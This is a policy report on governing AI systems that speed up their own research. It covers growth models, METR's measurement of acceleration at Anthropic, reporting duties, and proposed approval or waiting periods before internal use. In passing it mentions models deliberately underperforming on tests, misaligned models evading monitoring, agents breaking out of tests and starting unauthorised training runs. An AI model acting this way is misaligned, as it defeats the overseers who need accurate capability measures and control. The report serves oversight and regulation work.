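# Policy levers on AI acceleration that do not depend on controlling chips

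## How AI research can speed up without more chips

Software-driven acceleration is faster AI progress that comes from better algorithms, data and training methods rather than from more or better chips. It became a separate policy problem once AI systems began to do a large share of the research behind their successors. Governments have mostly tried to influence the pace of AI by restricting who may buy advanced chips or by attaching duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Those rules have little effect on a company that learns to get twice as much out of the chips it already owns. Other levers could still affect such a company by targeting its use of its own models, the people and files that carry its methods, and the finished models. They include reporting duties, approval requirements, outside evaluators, whistleblower protection, liability, security rules,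 limits on copying a model through its outputs, export-control orders, controls on hiring and review of publications.

### Where AI progress comes from

A developer can improve a model by using more computing power ("compute") to train a larger version, usually on more data, or by improving the software. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, defines software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) as everything apart from the hardware: the model's architecture, the training algorithm, methods for getting good data, fine-tuning after the main training run, and the scaffolding of tools and prompts that turns a model into an agent. Gains from better software are large. Forethought cites an estimate that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with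 a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

Better training recipes come from research labour and experiments. A researcher has an idea, such as a new way of mixing training data, writes the code, trains small models with and without the change, and compares them. This process needs both ideas and the chips to test them. Developers therefore use compute for many small experiments as well as for the big training run that follows.

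Until recently, people supplied all of the research labour. When a model can write the code, run the experiment and interpret the result, research becomes a feedback loop in which a better model supplies more and better labour, which produces better software, which produces a better model. This loop is called recursive self-improvement when AI systems do the work of building more capable successors. Weaker versions exist well before that point, in which people choose the goals and research agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step research tasks with little direction) do most of the remaining work.

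### When the loop accelerates

Progress in a closed loop does not necessarily accelerate. Researchers pick the easy improvements first, so later ones are harder to find, and many researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. For progress to accelerate on software alone, each doubling of software quality must more than double the rate of further gains. If it exactly doubles the rate, each doubling takes as long as the one before. If it less than doubles the rate, each doubling takes longer.

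Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) puts this into an equation borrowed from the economics of growth. Leaving out some constants, the rate at which software S improves is

dS/dt = a × (L^α × C^(1−α))^λ × S^(1−β)

where L is research labour, C is compute for experiments, α is the weight of labour against compute, λ (lambda) captures the crowding of parallel researchers, and β captures how fast ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, labour grows in proportion to software. Hold C fixed, put S in place of L, and the rate becomes proportional to S^(1+λα−β). Doubling S then more than doubles the rate exactly when λα is greater than β. Forethought writes the ratio λα/β as r, so the condition is r > 1. To give a feel for the sizes: if λα were 0.5, an r of 1.2 would make each doubling about 6% quicker than the last, and an r of 0.8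 would make each about 9% slower. Small differences in r compound over many doublings into quite different futures.

Nobody knows r well. Forethought's range is 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, which gives roughly a 60% chance that progress accelerates, at least at first. Its simulation begins with AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies thinking 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labour. Forethought guesses that this would speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. It estimates about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress (at recent rates, from compute and software together) would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. Forethought says it does not put much faith in the specific numbers, and its estimate of how far software is from its physical limits,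 which determines how long rapid progress can last, is close to guesswork.

The main objection is that experiments still need compute, and adding virtual researchers without adding chips leaves each one with a tiny share. Forethought's estimates already allow for this, which is why a 900-fold rise in labour produces only an eightfold speed-up. Forethought also points to surveys in which researchers who imagined having a tenth of their compute expected to work only about 40% more slowly. But the equation assumes that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. If labour and experiments are closer to strict complements, then beyond some point more labour adds nothing. Forethought names Erdil and Barnett among the sceptics, who doubt that such a loop would last beyond about a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency. A related objection is that training each new generation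 takes months. The reply to both is that better algorithms also reduce the compute and time that experiments and training runs need. Past progress supports this reply, but compute was growing then too, so better algorithms have never had to sustain progress on their own.

### What the measurements show

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published more than any other company about using its own AI to speed up its AI research. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was about four times as much output as without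 AI, which the company also thinks is somewhat high. Kwa (2026), of the evaluation group METR, applied standard economic assumptions to the code figure and estimated that coding agents alone more than double researchers' speed, though some of his colleagues dispute this.

Some of Anthropic's tests hold the task fixed, which makes the results easier to interpret. In one test, models are given code that trains a small model and told to make it run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Models are weaker at judging what to try next. Anthropic asked them for a better next step at 129 points where its researchers had taken a wrong path. The best model beat the human choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best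 model of November 2025. At 127 other points, where the researcher's choice had been strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, up from zero in February, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). Claude "leads" a task when it does most of it from a high-level prompt under human supervision. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at the company.

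All of this describes the effort going into research. The best evidence on whether models are improving faster is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR measured progress with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models on one scale by their benchmark scores. It found that scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

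The result depends on the method. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. The result also depends on models the public had not seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once METR added recent internal models. The index covers well-specified tasks, so Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, is right to question how far the finding applies to messier work. METR itself summarizes the result as a doubling but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

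The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish. METR is confident that it was not faster growth in training compute, and guesses that AI labour now accounts for about 80% of it. Anthropic used its right to redact most of the evidence for that judgement from the published version. Other possible causes include "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and the heavier reinforcement learning and greater use of compute at answer time that arrived with them. Epoch AI, which maintains the public index, found acceleration in three of four capability measures, and the best fit gave reasoning models a separate trend that was two to three times steeper. METR accepts that causes other than AI labour probably contributed in late 2025.

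*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that much of the company's speed-up depends on more compute for experiments, as distinct from compute for the final training run. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has good reason to buy more chips to test them. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so ten times the labour gives about 3.5 times the progress if compute is unchanged, and ten times if compute also grows tenfold. After allowing for the added compute, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI and concludes that rules on research compute look more attractive as a result.

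Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the same inputs and reaches a more alarming conclusion. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. If overall progress is twice as fast and training compute is growing no faster than before, software must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens that range to two to three times because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Labour is one of two inputs to software, so if the two matter about equally, labour must have risen by roughly the square of that wider range, or four- to ninefold. Because easy ideas also run out sooner now, she estimates an increase of about tenfold, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold. Her estimate assumes that METR is right to attribute the speed-up to AI, which Tadepalli disputes.

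The doubling matters for policy because Anthropic's own safety rules include a similar threshold. According to Cotra, the company defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. Anthropic stated in its filing for a public share offering that it "may imminently meet" that threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's evidence suggests that full automation is still some way off. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at the company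 saw "signs of life".

### Why chips became the usual point of control

Chips are well suited to regulation. They are physical objects, so inspectors can find them and customs officers can hold them at a port. Regulators can count them and work out how much computation a given number of a given model provides. A chip in one company's data centre cannot also be in another's. Few firms can make them. A handful of companies design the advanced ones, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates most of these, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines that the most advanced fabrication requires. Controls on chips leak, but they still apply to physical objects that can be tracked and seized. Algorithmic improvements are harder to control, because one may fit in a paragraph, its owner keeps it after someone else copies it, and a rival may come up with it independently.

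Chips also give the law a convenient number. A rule can apply to any model trained with more than, say, 10^26 operations, and a developer can work out in advance whether it is covered. The trouble is that the number stays put while the capability behind it gets cheaper. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a capability that needed 10^26 operations needs a third of that after one year and a ninth, about 1.1 × 10^25, after two. Faster software progress wears the threshold down faster:

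| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times (doubling every 8 months) | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 4 times (doubling every 6 months) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 9 times (tripling every 6 months) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^23 |

The eight-month row follows the historical estimate for training. Forethought uses six months to allow for gains that the estimate leaves out. The last row shows tripling at double speed. A fixed threshold still covers the company at the frontier, which uses the compute it saves for even larger runs, but no longer covers everyone else who reaches the capability that first worried legislators. Lowering the threshold every year would help, but it would also bring in more and more small developers. Forethought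 concludes that regulators would need to monitor companies' research progress and evaluate their strongest internal models.

### Four tests of enforceability

A lever that does without chips has to find some other hold, and four tests show how good the hold is.

*Visibility* is whether outsiders can see a breach. A data centre draws power and shows up on satellite images, but 30,000 agents rewriting training code inside it look much like 30,000 agents doing anything else. METR needed eleven weeks of privileged access to produce an estimate with a wide interval. In February, METR (2026) also reported that its randomised trials of AI-assisted programming had become unreliable. Its evaluators returned to the problem in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder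 to measure".

*Attribution* is whether an authority can trace the breach to a particular person or company. If a training trick turns up at a rival laboratory, the authority can't tell from the trick itself whether a departing employee brought it, an intruder stole it, or the rival's own researchers found it.

*Speed* is whether the authority can act before the thing it wants to prevent has happened. This matters because a court cannot recall a file once it has been copied. If AI research moves twice as fast, a six-month investigation spans what used to be a year of progress.

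*Jurisdiction* is whether the authority has power over whoever is responsible. An American regulator can send an order to a company in San Francisco, but it has much less power over a developer abroad that owns no American assets and needs no American supplier.

### The leader and the followers

The levers also differ in whose progress they slow. Some slow the leading developer by acting on the loop in which its models help with its research. These include reporting of internal use, a waiting period before a new model may do research, on-site evaluators, and protection for employees who report a breach. Others slow followers, who catch up by copying, hiring, stealing or rediscovering. These include security for model weights, limits on distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and controls on who may work where. Review of publications mostly slows followers, though it would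 also slow a leader that builds on open research.

A policy that slows only the leading laboratory lets the others catch up, so the frontier may pass to someone less careful. Anthropic makes this argument about pauses, saying that if one laboratory stopped, it would mainly change who is in front. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the logic does not depend on who states it. A policy that slows only the followers leaves the leader's research loop running as fast as before, with less competition and fewer outsiders able to check what it has built.

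The two aims also conflict over information. Anthropic described its cuts to METR's assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the measurements a regulator would need to judge how fast AI is speeding up the leader's research are ones a follower would like to steal. A government that gains access to the leading laboratory must therefore keep what it learns there secret.

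## Reporting duties on the internal use of frontier models

A reporting duty lets a company use its own models for research but requires it to report what the models can do and how it uses them. Governments lack this information because developers often start using a model inside the company well before they release it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026), a guide from the think tank IAPS, gives two examples. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and even then only a small group of cybersecurity partners received it. Delaney and colleagues expect developers to become more reluctant to sell models that speed up AI research, since competitors could use them too. If so, public releases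 will reveal less and less about the leading laboratory's progress.

### How a reporting duty works

The simplest trigger for a reporting duty is a compute threshold, such as the 10^26 operations in California's law, though it covers fewer capable models as software improves. Delaney and colleagues prefer a trigger based on relative risk, under which a developer must report on an internal system that is riskier than anything it has released. The system might be riskier because it is more capable, lacks the usual safety filters, or was trained with a new method that makes its aims harder to check. The developer then checks whether its last safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe, still holds. It must file an update within 14 days if the case no longer holds, and every three months otherwise, because many small updates to internal models can add up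 to a large change.

The problem with this trigger is that the developer judges its own safety case. A fixed schedule is cruder but easier to enforce, since anyone can see when a report is late. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a 2026 paper by Charnock, Moreno and colleagues for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, combines the two. It proposes a report after any significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner, but concedes that changes may come so often that companies rush the reports or do them badly.

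After taking its measurements, the developer usually writes a full report for the regulator and a redacted one for the public. Delaney and colleagues would let companies cut intellectual property and anything dangerous from the public version. They would also put information on insider threats in a separate confidential annex, because describing who has access to a model and how the company monitors them would help a disloyal employee. In their advice on redaction, they also consider the chance that a misbehaving AI system will read the published report.

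Finally, the effect of a reporting duty depends on what the recipient may do with the report. An office that can only file it will learn something about the trend, while one that can demand the underlying records, send examiners or order a fix can change what happens inside the company.

### What the law requires

Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers, and the European Union has a code of practice that companies may sign. The status of each measure in early December 2026 is as follows.

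| Instrument | Status | What the developer must provide | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Public safety framework that covers internal use; summaries of internal-use risk to the state | Every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" |
| New York, RAISE Act | Enacted; duties begin in January 2027 | Much the same, with confidential summaries to the state | Quarterly |
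| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | Published safety protocols and risk assessments; incident reports; an independent audit | Set by the Act |
| EU Code of Practice | Published; binds signatories only | Model report to the European AI Office, including the model's use in building other models | Tied to the model; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 (Center Forward, 2026), requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around the people and systems overseeing it. They must also review their safeguards before they use a model "extensively internally". Developers send summaries of their risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services. They must report critical safety incidents much sooner,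 within 15 days in general and within 24 hours where someone may be about to die or suffer serious injury. The law also protects employees who report certain dangers. New York's text on internal use is nearly identical.

Illinois is the only American jurisdiction that requires developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). KPMG (2026) describes the rest of the Illinois law as based on those of California and New York. More states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts built around the same published safety frameworks, but notes that the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

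SB 53's main weakness in addressing software-driven acceleration is that it requires developers to report on catastrophic risk. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* quotes the law's definition as "serious injury to more than 50 people" or damage of $1 billion. Speeding up research does not directly cause such harm, so a company that sees no path from its research agents to a disaster on that scale can file a short summary that leaves out how much work the agents do. The EU Code addresses acceleration more directly, because it lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk that signatories must assess.

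SB 53 and RAISE also set no minimum standard for a developer's safety plan. A state can object when a company breaks its own promises but has little basis to object when those promises are weak. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours light regulation, compares the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants federal rules, draws the opposite conclusion because, it says, all three leading companies have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises over the past two years. Both groups could accept better reporting, since a regulator would need the data before setting standards.

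### Does the EU AI Act reach models used only inside a company?

The EU Code explains how a company can comply with the EU AI Act, so the Code's force depends partly on what the Act covers. The Act does not explicitly mention internal use. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues in detail that the Act generally covers it, though Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, calls the question open.

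The argument depends on a few phrases in Article 2. The Act applies to providers who place AI systems on the market or put them "into service" in the EU, and a company can put a system into service for its own use. It also applies to users of AI systems who are located in the EU, and to foreign companies whose systems produce output that someone uses there. An American developer with a research office in Paris could therefore come under the Act when its Paris staff use an unreleased model, or perhaps when they use only its output.

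A company that wanted to stay outside the Act could argue that it covers *systems* once they are put into service, but general-purpose *models* only once they are placed on the market, so a model used only internally does not trigger the rules for models. Apollo Research answers that a model used for real work is part of a system with tools and permissions, and that Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats such a model as placed on the market. The company could also rely on Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research reads that exemption as ending when internal deployment begins, though exactly which activities it covers is unsettled.

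The hardest objection to applying the EU AI Act to internal use rests on Article 2(6), which exempts systems built and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A developer could argue that this covers its research agents. However, the preamble distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research, and an agent that improves next year's commercial model seems to be doing the product-oriented kind. Apollo Research would limit the exemption to cases like models built purely for experiments, such as a simulated fruit fly. That seems the better reading of "sole purpose", but the European Commission could choose a wider one. A developer whose agents all work outside Europe could also argue that they fall outside the Act's territorial scope.

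### Proposals for fuller reports

Even a developer clearly covered by SB 53 or the Code has wide discretion over what to write in its report. Delaney and colleagues would organise the report around two threats: a model that misbehaves on its own initiative and an employee who misuses one. For each, the developer would give evidence on means, motive and opportunity, meaning whether the model or person could do serious harm, whether they are inclined to, and whether the company's controls would let them. The report should also present the strongest arguments against its conclusion. An argument that a model lacks the means to do harm will go out of date first, because the next model may have them.

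Charnock and colleagues sort their questions into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Under capabilities, a developer would explain how its internal models differ from its public ones and what share of its internal inference compute they use. The usage section would cover the tasks the models do, how long they run without human steering, and what share of changes to the training pipeline human experts review. The mitigations section would describe monitoring and attempts to defeat it. The governance section would cover prohibited uses, access, and the company's plans for responding to worrying behaviour.

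*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint ARI published in August 2026, contains the proposal aimed most directly at acceleration. It borrows from American securities law, under which listed companies file quarterly accounts and report major events within days. Developers would report every quarter on the automation of their AI research, and again within four business days of discovering a material change. The rules would cover developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would have to revise the compute threshold on a fixed schedule as algorithms improve, and eventually replace it with a test of capability. It could follow up a filing by examining the developer or hiring an accredited verifier to do so. Developers would be penalized for knowingly false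 statements and missing records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone.

ARI returned to the subject in the autumn. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 26 October that the group's framework would give the US government a closer look at AI's role in developing new models, while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with developers. Both the framework and the August blueprint are non-binding proposals.

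### Measures of acceleration and how to game them

The share of research done by agents is the most obvious thing to ask companies to report. ARI would measure it as the proportion of compute a company devotes to autonomous work in each category of research. Delaney and colleagues suggest a similar comparison between experiments designed and coded by AI systems and those done by people. Computing time leaves records an examiner can inspect, so it is a better basis for reporting than staff estimates of hours saved. The weakness is that companies can interpret "autonomous" differently. If a researcher types one sentence, leaves an agent to run 200 experiments and approves the result, a company that wants to look cautious can call the work human-led, while one courting investors has reason to call it autonomous. Anthropic's figure for the share of its research that Claude "leads" depends on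 a definition of this kind.

Research speed-up is closer to what a regulator wants to know, but it is harder to measure. A developer can report how much less compute it now needs to reach a given test score, run controlled comparisons of people working with and without AI, or survey its staff. The results of all three depend on choices the developer makes. METR's estimates for Anthropic varied so much with the analysis that a developer free to pick its method each quarter could report almost no change or a near-tripling without saying anything false. Surveys are worse, because the developer chooses both the question and the people who answer it. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers pay attention to the wording, the selection of respondents and the time respondents spend on each question.

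The capability gap between internal and public models shows how much progress outsiders cannot see. A developer could make the gap look smaller by testing an early version of its internal model, replacing experimental versions so often that none counts as a new model, or choosing a benchmark on which both models score near the maximum. Charnock and colleagues recommend RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two tests of research and programming ability, but acknowledge that the strongest models may be close to the maximum score on both. The model may also deliberately underperform. A regulator could make some of this harder by choosing the test and its date and keeping the tasks secret.

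### A specimen entry

Suppose a developer files the following for two successive quarters. The rows combine measures from the proposals above, and California's law requires none of them.

| Measure | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used for research (April–June = 100) | 100 | 150 |
| Share used by autonomous agents | 35% | 55% |
| Changes to the training code | 48,000 | 192,000 |
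| Share of changes checked by a person | 30% | 30% |
| Full-time reviewers | 20 | 20 |
| Fall in compute needed to reach a fixed test score | 23% | 40% |
| Score on secret research tasks, best internal model | 50% | 64% |
| Score on the same tasks, best public model | 46% | 47% |

The agents' share of compute rises by 20 percentage points, but this understates the shift because nearly all the new capacity goes to agents. Their compute rises from 35 to 82.5, while the compute for human-directed work rises only from 65 to 67.5.

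The share of changes reviewed stayed steady, but reviewers had much less time for each one. Twenty people checked 14,400 changes in the earlier quarter and 57,600 in the later one. With 64 working days in a quarter, each reviewer's load rose from about 11 changes a day to 45, and the time for each fell from over 40 minutes to under 11. ARI anticipates this problem by including in its test of meaningful oversight whether a supervisor can still assess each action properly given the volume and speed of AI output. The developer would therefore have to report the strain on reviewers as well as the percentage of changes reviewed.

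The fall in compute needed for a fixed score implies that software efficiency was doubling about every eight months, close to the historical average, and then about every four months. One quarter is a short period, so the change could be noise. If it is real, extra chips explain some of it. With the weights in Tadepalli's model, 50% more research compute would raise the pace of software progress by about 20%, and the rest of the near-doubling would need roughly two and a half times as much research labour. A regulator who saw only the efficiency figure could not tell how much of the increase came from compute and how much from labour. Someone watching public releases would see almost no sign of the increase, since the best public model improved by a single point.

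The rules also differ in how soon a report is due. If the new internal model went into use on Monday 3 August and the developer recognised the change that day, ARI's rule would require a filing by 7 August. The 14-day rule in the IAPS guide would require one by 17 August if the model invalidated the old safety case. A developer that reported only quarterly, and had last done so on 30 June, could wait until 30 September, giving the agents eight weeks to work on the next model.

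### Trade secrets and public visibility

Developers can fairly object that entries like this one expose sensitive information. A jump in research compute may reveal a new training run months before release, and a list of the tasks given to agents may show a competitor which parts of the work are worth automating. Details of monitoring could help an intruder or a misaligned model avoid it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge these risks and propose varying the detail by audience, with broad or delayed figures for the public and precise ones for regulators and trusted assessors under confidentiality agreements. ARI would add security controls for the filings and exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests.

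This reply is a convincing answer to the claim that regulators should not see the data. Companies already share sensitive material with auditors, and Anthropic has published its own estimates of how much AI helps its staff. Confidentiality can't remove the risk that a regulator dislikes what it finds, but avoiding embarrassment is a weaker reason for secrecy than protecting information from competitors. The reply does depend on government offices keeping the filings secure, and state agencies would have to build that security.

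The case for public disclosure is less settled. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that companies publish information on trends and risks in automated AI research. It also wants Congress to legislate for transparency and to give CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year. Publication would let outside researchers and voters see how large the gap between internal and public models has become, but competitors could also learn that they are falling behind. Charnock and colleagues warn that news of a big shift of compute towards internal use might push other companies to speed up their own automation. The four disclosures they would put first, because these burden companies least, include the gap between internal and public models and the human review of training changes, but not compute.

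Some proposals would give outsiders access to the models themselves, since the reliability of a report depends on the developer's honesty. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because published frameworks create a record that others can hold against them. That record deters only false statements that someone can disprove. Charnock and colleagues also point to a more direct check, a joint risk assessment for which four developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) let METR examine the strongest models they had in internal use. This lets outside evaluators test a company's account without publishing its figures.

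Under ARI's compromise, the public would get an annual report that combines the confidential filings, plus separate summaries on safety and oversight. But with only a handful of developers in the scheme, each could subtract its own numbers from the total and make a decent guess at the others'.

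## Approval and waiting periods before models do AI research

Under a reporting duty, a developer can use a new model to help build its successor the day training ends and tell the regulator afterwards. An approval rule would make the developer get permission first. A waiting period is a cruder rule, under which the developer would have to wait a fixed time after finishing a model before using it to help improve later ones, whatever the tests find. No American law imposes either rule on internal use. The federal government informally holds up some releases, and ARI wrote in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly preventing them on "unspecified criteria". But a check at release comes late, since the developer may already have spent months using the model to help build its successor.

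In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of several companies' tests. On 16 September, ARI (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote to Senate leaders to ask for mandatory, independent audits and more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". By the second week of December, lawmakers in Washington and Sacramento had published several bills on the subject. The bills differ mainly in who decides and how early.

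### How approval before internal use would work

A law that requires approval or a waiting period before a developer runs research agents built on a new model must first define which developers it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. This approach suits research inside a laboratory because a company that spends billions of dollars on AI stays covered even when better software lets it train its next model with far less compute.

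The law also has to name the event that starts the process, presumably the first use of the model for anything except testing. Testing has to be exempt because nobody can assess a model without running it, but the exemption is also the easiest way around the rule. If a tester asks the model to speed up the company's real training code, the company gets faster training code as well as a test result. A sound exemption would keep such output out of the codebase until approval.

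Next the developer files evidence on how well the model does AI research, whether it tries to deceive its overseers, and how the developer will limit the model's access, log its actions and check its work. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) suggests that a regulator could also ask the developer to show that it still understands the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its systems, even as agents take over that work. It also suggests asking for tools that detect agents misusing compute, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs.

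Someone must then judge the evidence against a standard. Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), risk mitigation is acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That test works badly for research agents because their main benefit is faster AI research. A developer could count this in the model's favour, even though a pacing law exists to limit it. A better test would be whether people can still follow, check and reverse what the agents do.

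The deadline matters most when the regulator fails to answer. Under American merger law, companies planning a large merger notify the government and normally wait 30 days. If the government does nothing, they may go ahead. If they close the deal early, they face a civil penalty for each day of the breach. Under the same rule, the developer in the example could start its agents on 31 March unless the regulator objected. This protects companies from slow officials, but a short-staffed agency would end up approving, by default, models it had never looked at. If the law required explicit approval instead, the same backlog would halt the developer's work.

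An appeal raises a similar problem. If the model stays idle while a court hears the case, the developer loses research time even when it wins. If the model may run in the meantime, a 60-day case lets it work on its successor for half of a four-month development cycle, and the government cannot undo that work by winning.

Penalties for starting early have the same weakness. A daily fine deters a company only if it exceeds the value of the head start, and paying it doesn't remove the improvements from the training code. A tougher law could restart the waiting period or forbid the company from using whatever the early work produced. Inspectors would then need logs showing which model made each change.

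### Which proposals reach internal use

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, goes furthest in regulating work inside AI companies. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models against federal standards before internal or external deployment. CAISI could also make companies observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated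 AI research. But the draft would not require CAISI to set limits, so an administration that disliked them could leave them unset. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, and the government could use emergency powers against models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

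Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a full licensing system, but companies would need a licence only to release a model, so a company that kept its best model to itself would not need one. Hashim and colleagues describe the Act as putting the administration's current practice into law, with independent organisations doing the testing.

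Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with Lori Trahan, who has since revised it without him. The July text defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which excludes internal use. Large developers must still publish a framework that covers how they decide whether to use a model internally, and an outside auditor checks every year that they follow it. But each developer sets its own risk thresholds and makes the decision. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on that version, notes that a developer would have to report some incidents, including loss of control of a model, even when they caused no harm. It criticizes the bill for letting the government see a lot but act only on large events. The revised bill remains the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

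Another weakness of the July text is that the regulator may raise the compute and spending thresholds but not lower them, even though the bill lists advances in algorithmic efficiency among the things to consider. As software improves, thresholds that cannot be lowered will miss a growing number of capable developers.

*Politico* published a leaked copy of Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the draft addresses the risks of automated AI research. But to stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not be required to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. Because the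 government would have to sue first, it would usually act after the research had begun. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, although Anthropic has since said it would revise that language.

ARI's August blueprint also relies on the courts, but it would let the government seek an order against development and internal deployment as well as external use.

State senator Josh Becker introduced California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, lists its main provisions as a delay before new models can do AI research, a cap on the share of compute that goes to such research, minimum spending on safety and security, and potentially limits on the speed or even the level of capability. The government would decide how the limits change over time. A companion bill, AB 1, deals mainly with outside evaluators.

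| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Does it reach internal use? | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, through testing beforehand and possible limits on growth | CAISI and the Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced 3 December | The licence applies to release | New Commerce regulator |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | Through the developer's own framework (July text) | The developer; Commerce for dangerous models |
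| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October, not introduced | Partly, through provisions on automated research | A federal court |
| SB 27 | Introduced 7 December | Yes, through a delay and a cap on research compute | California |

The three federal proposals will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them in the next Congress.

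### The 14-day wait and the case for pacing

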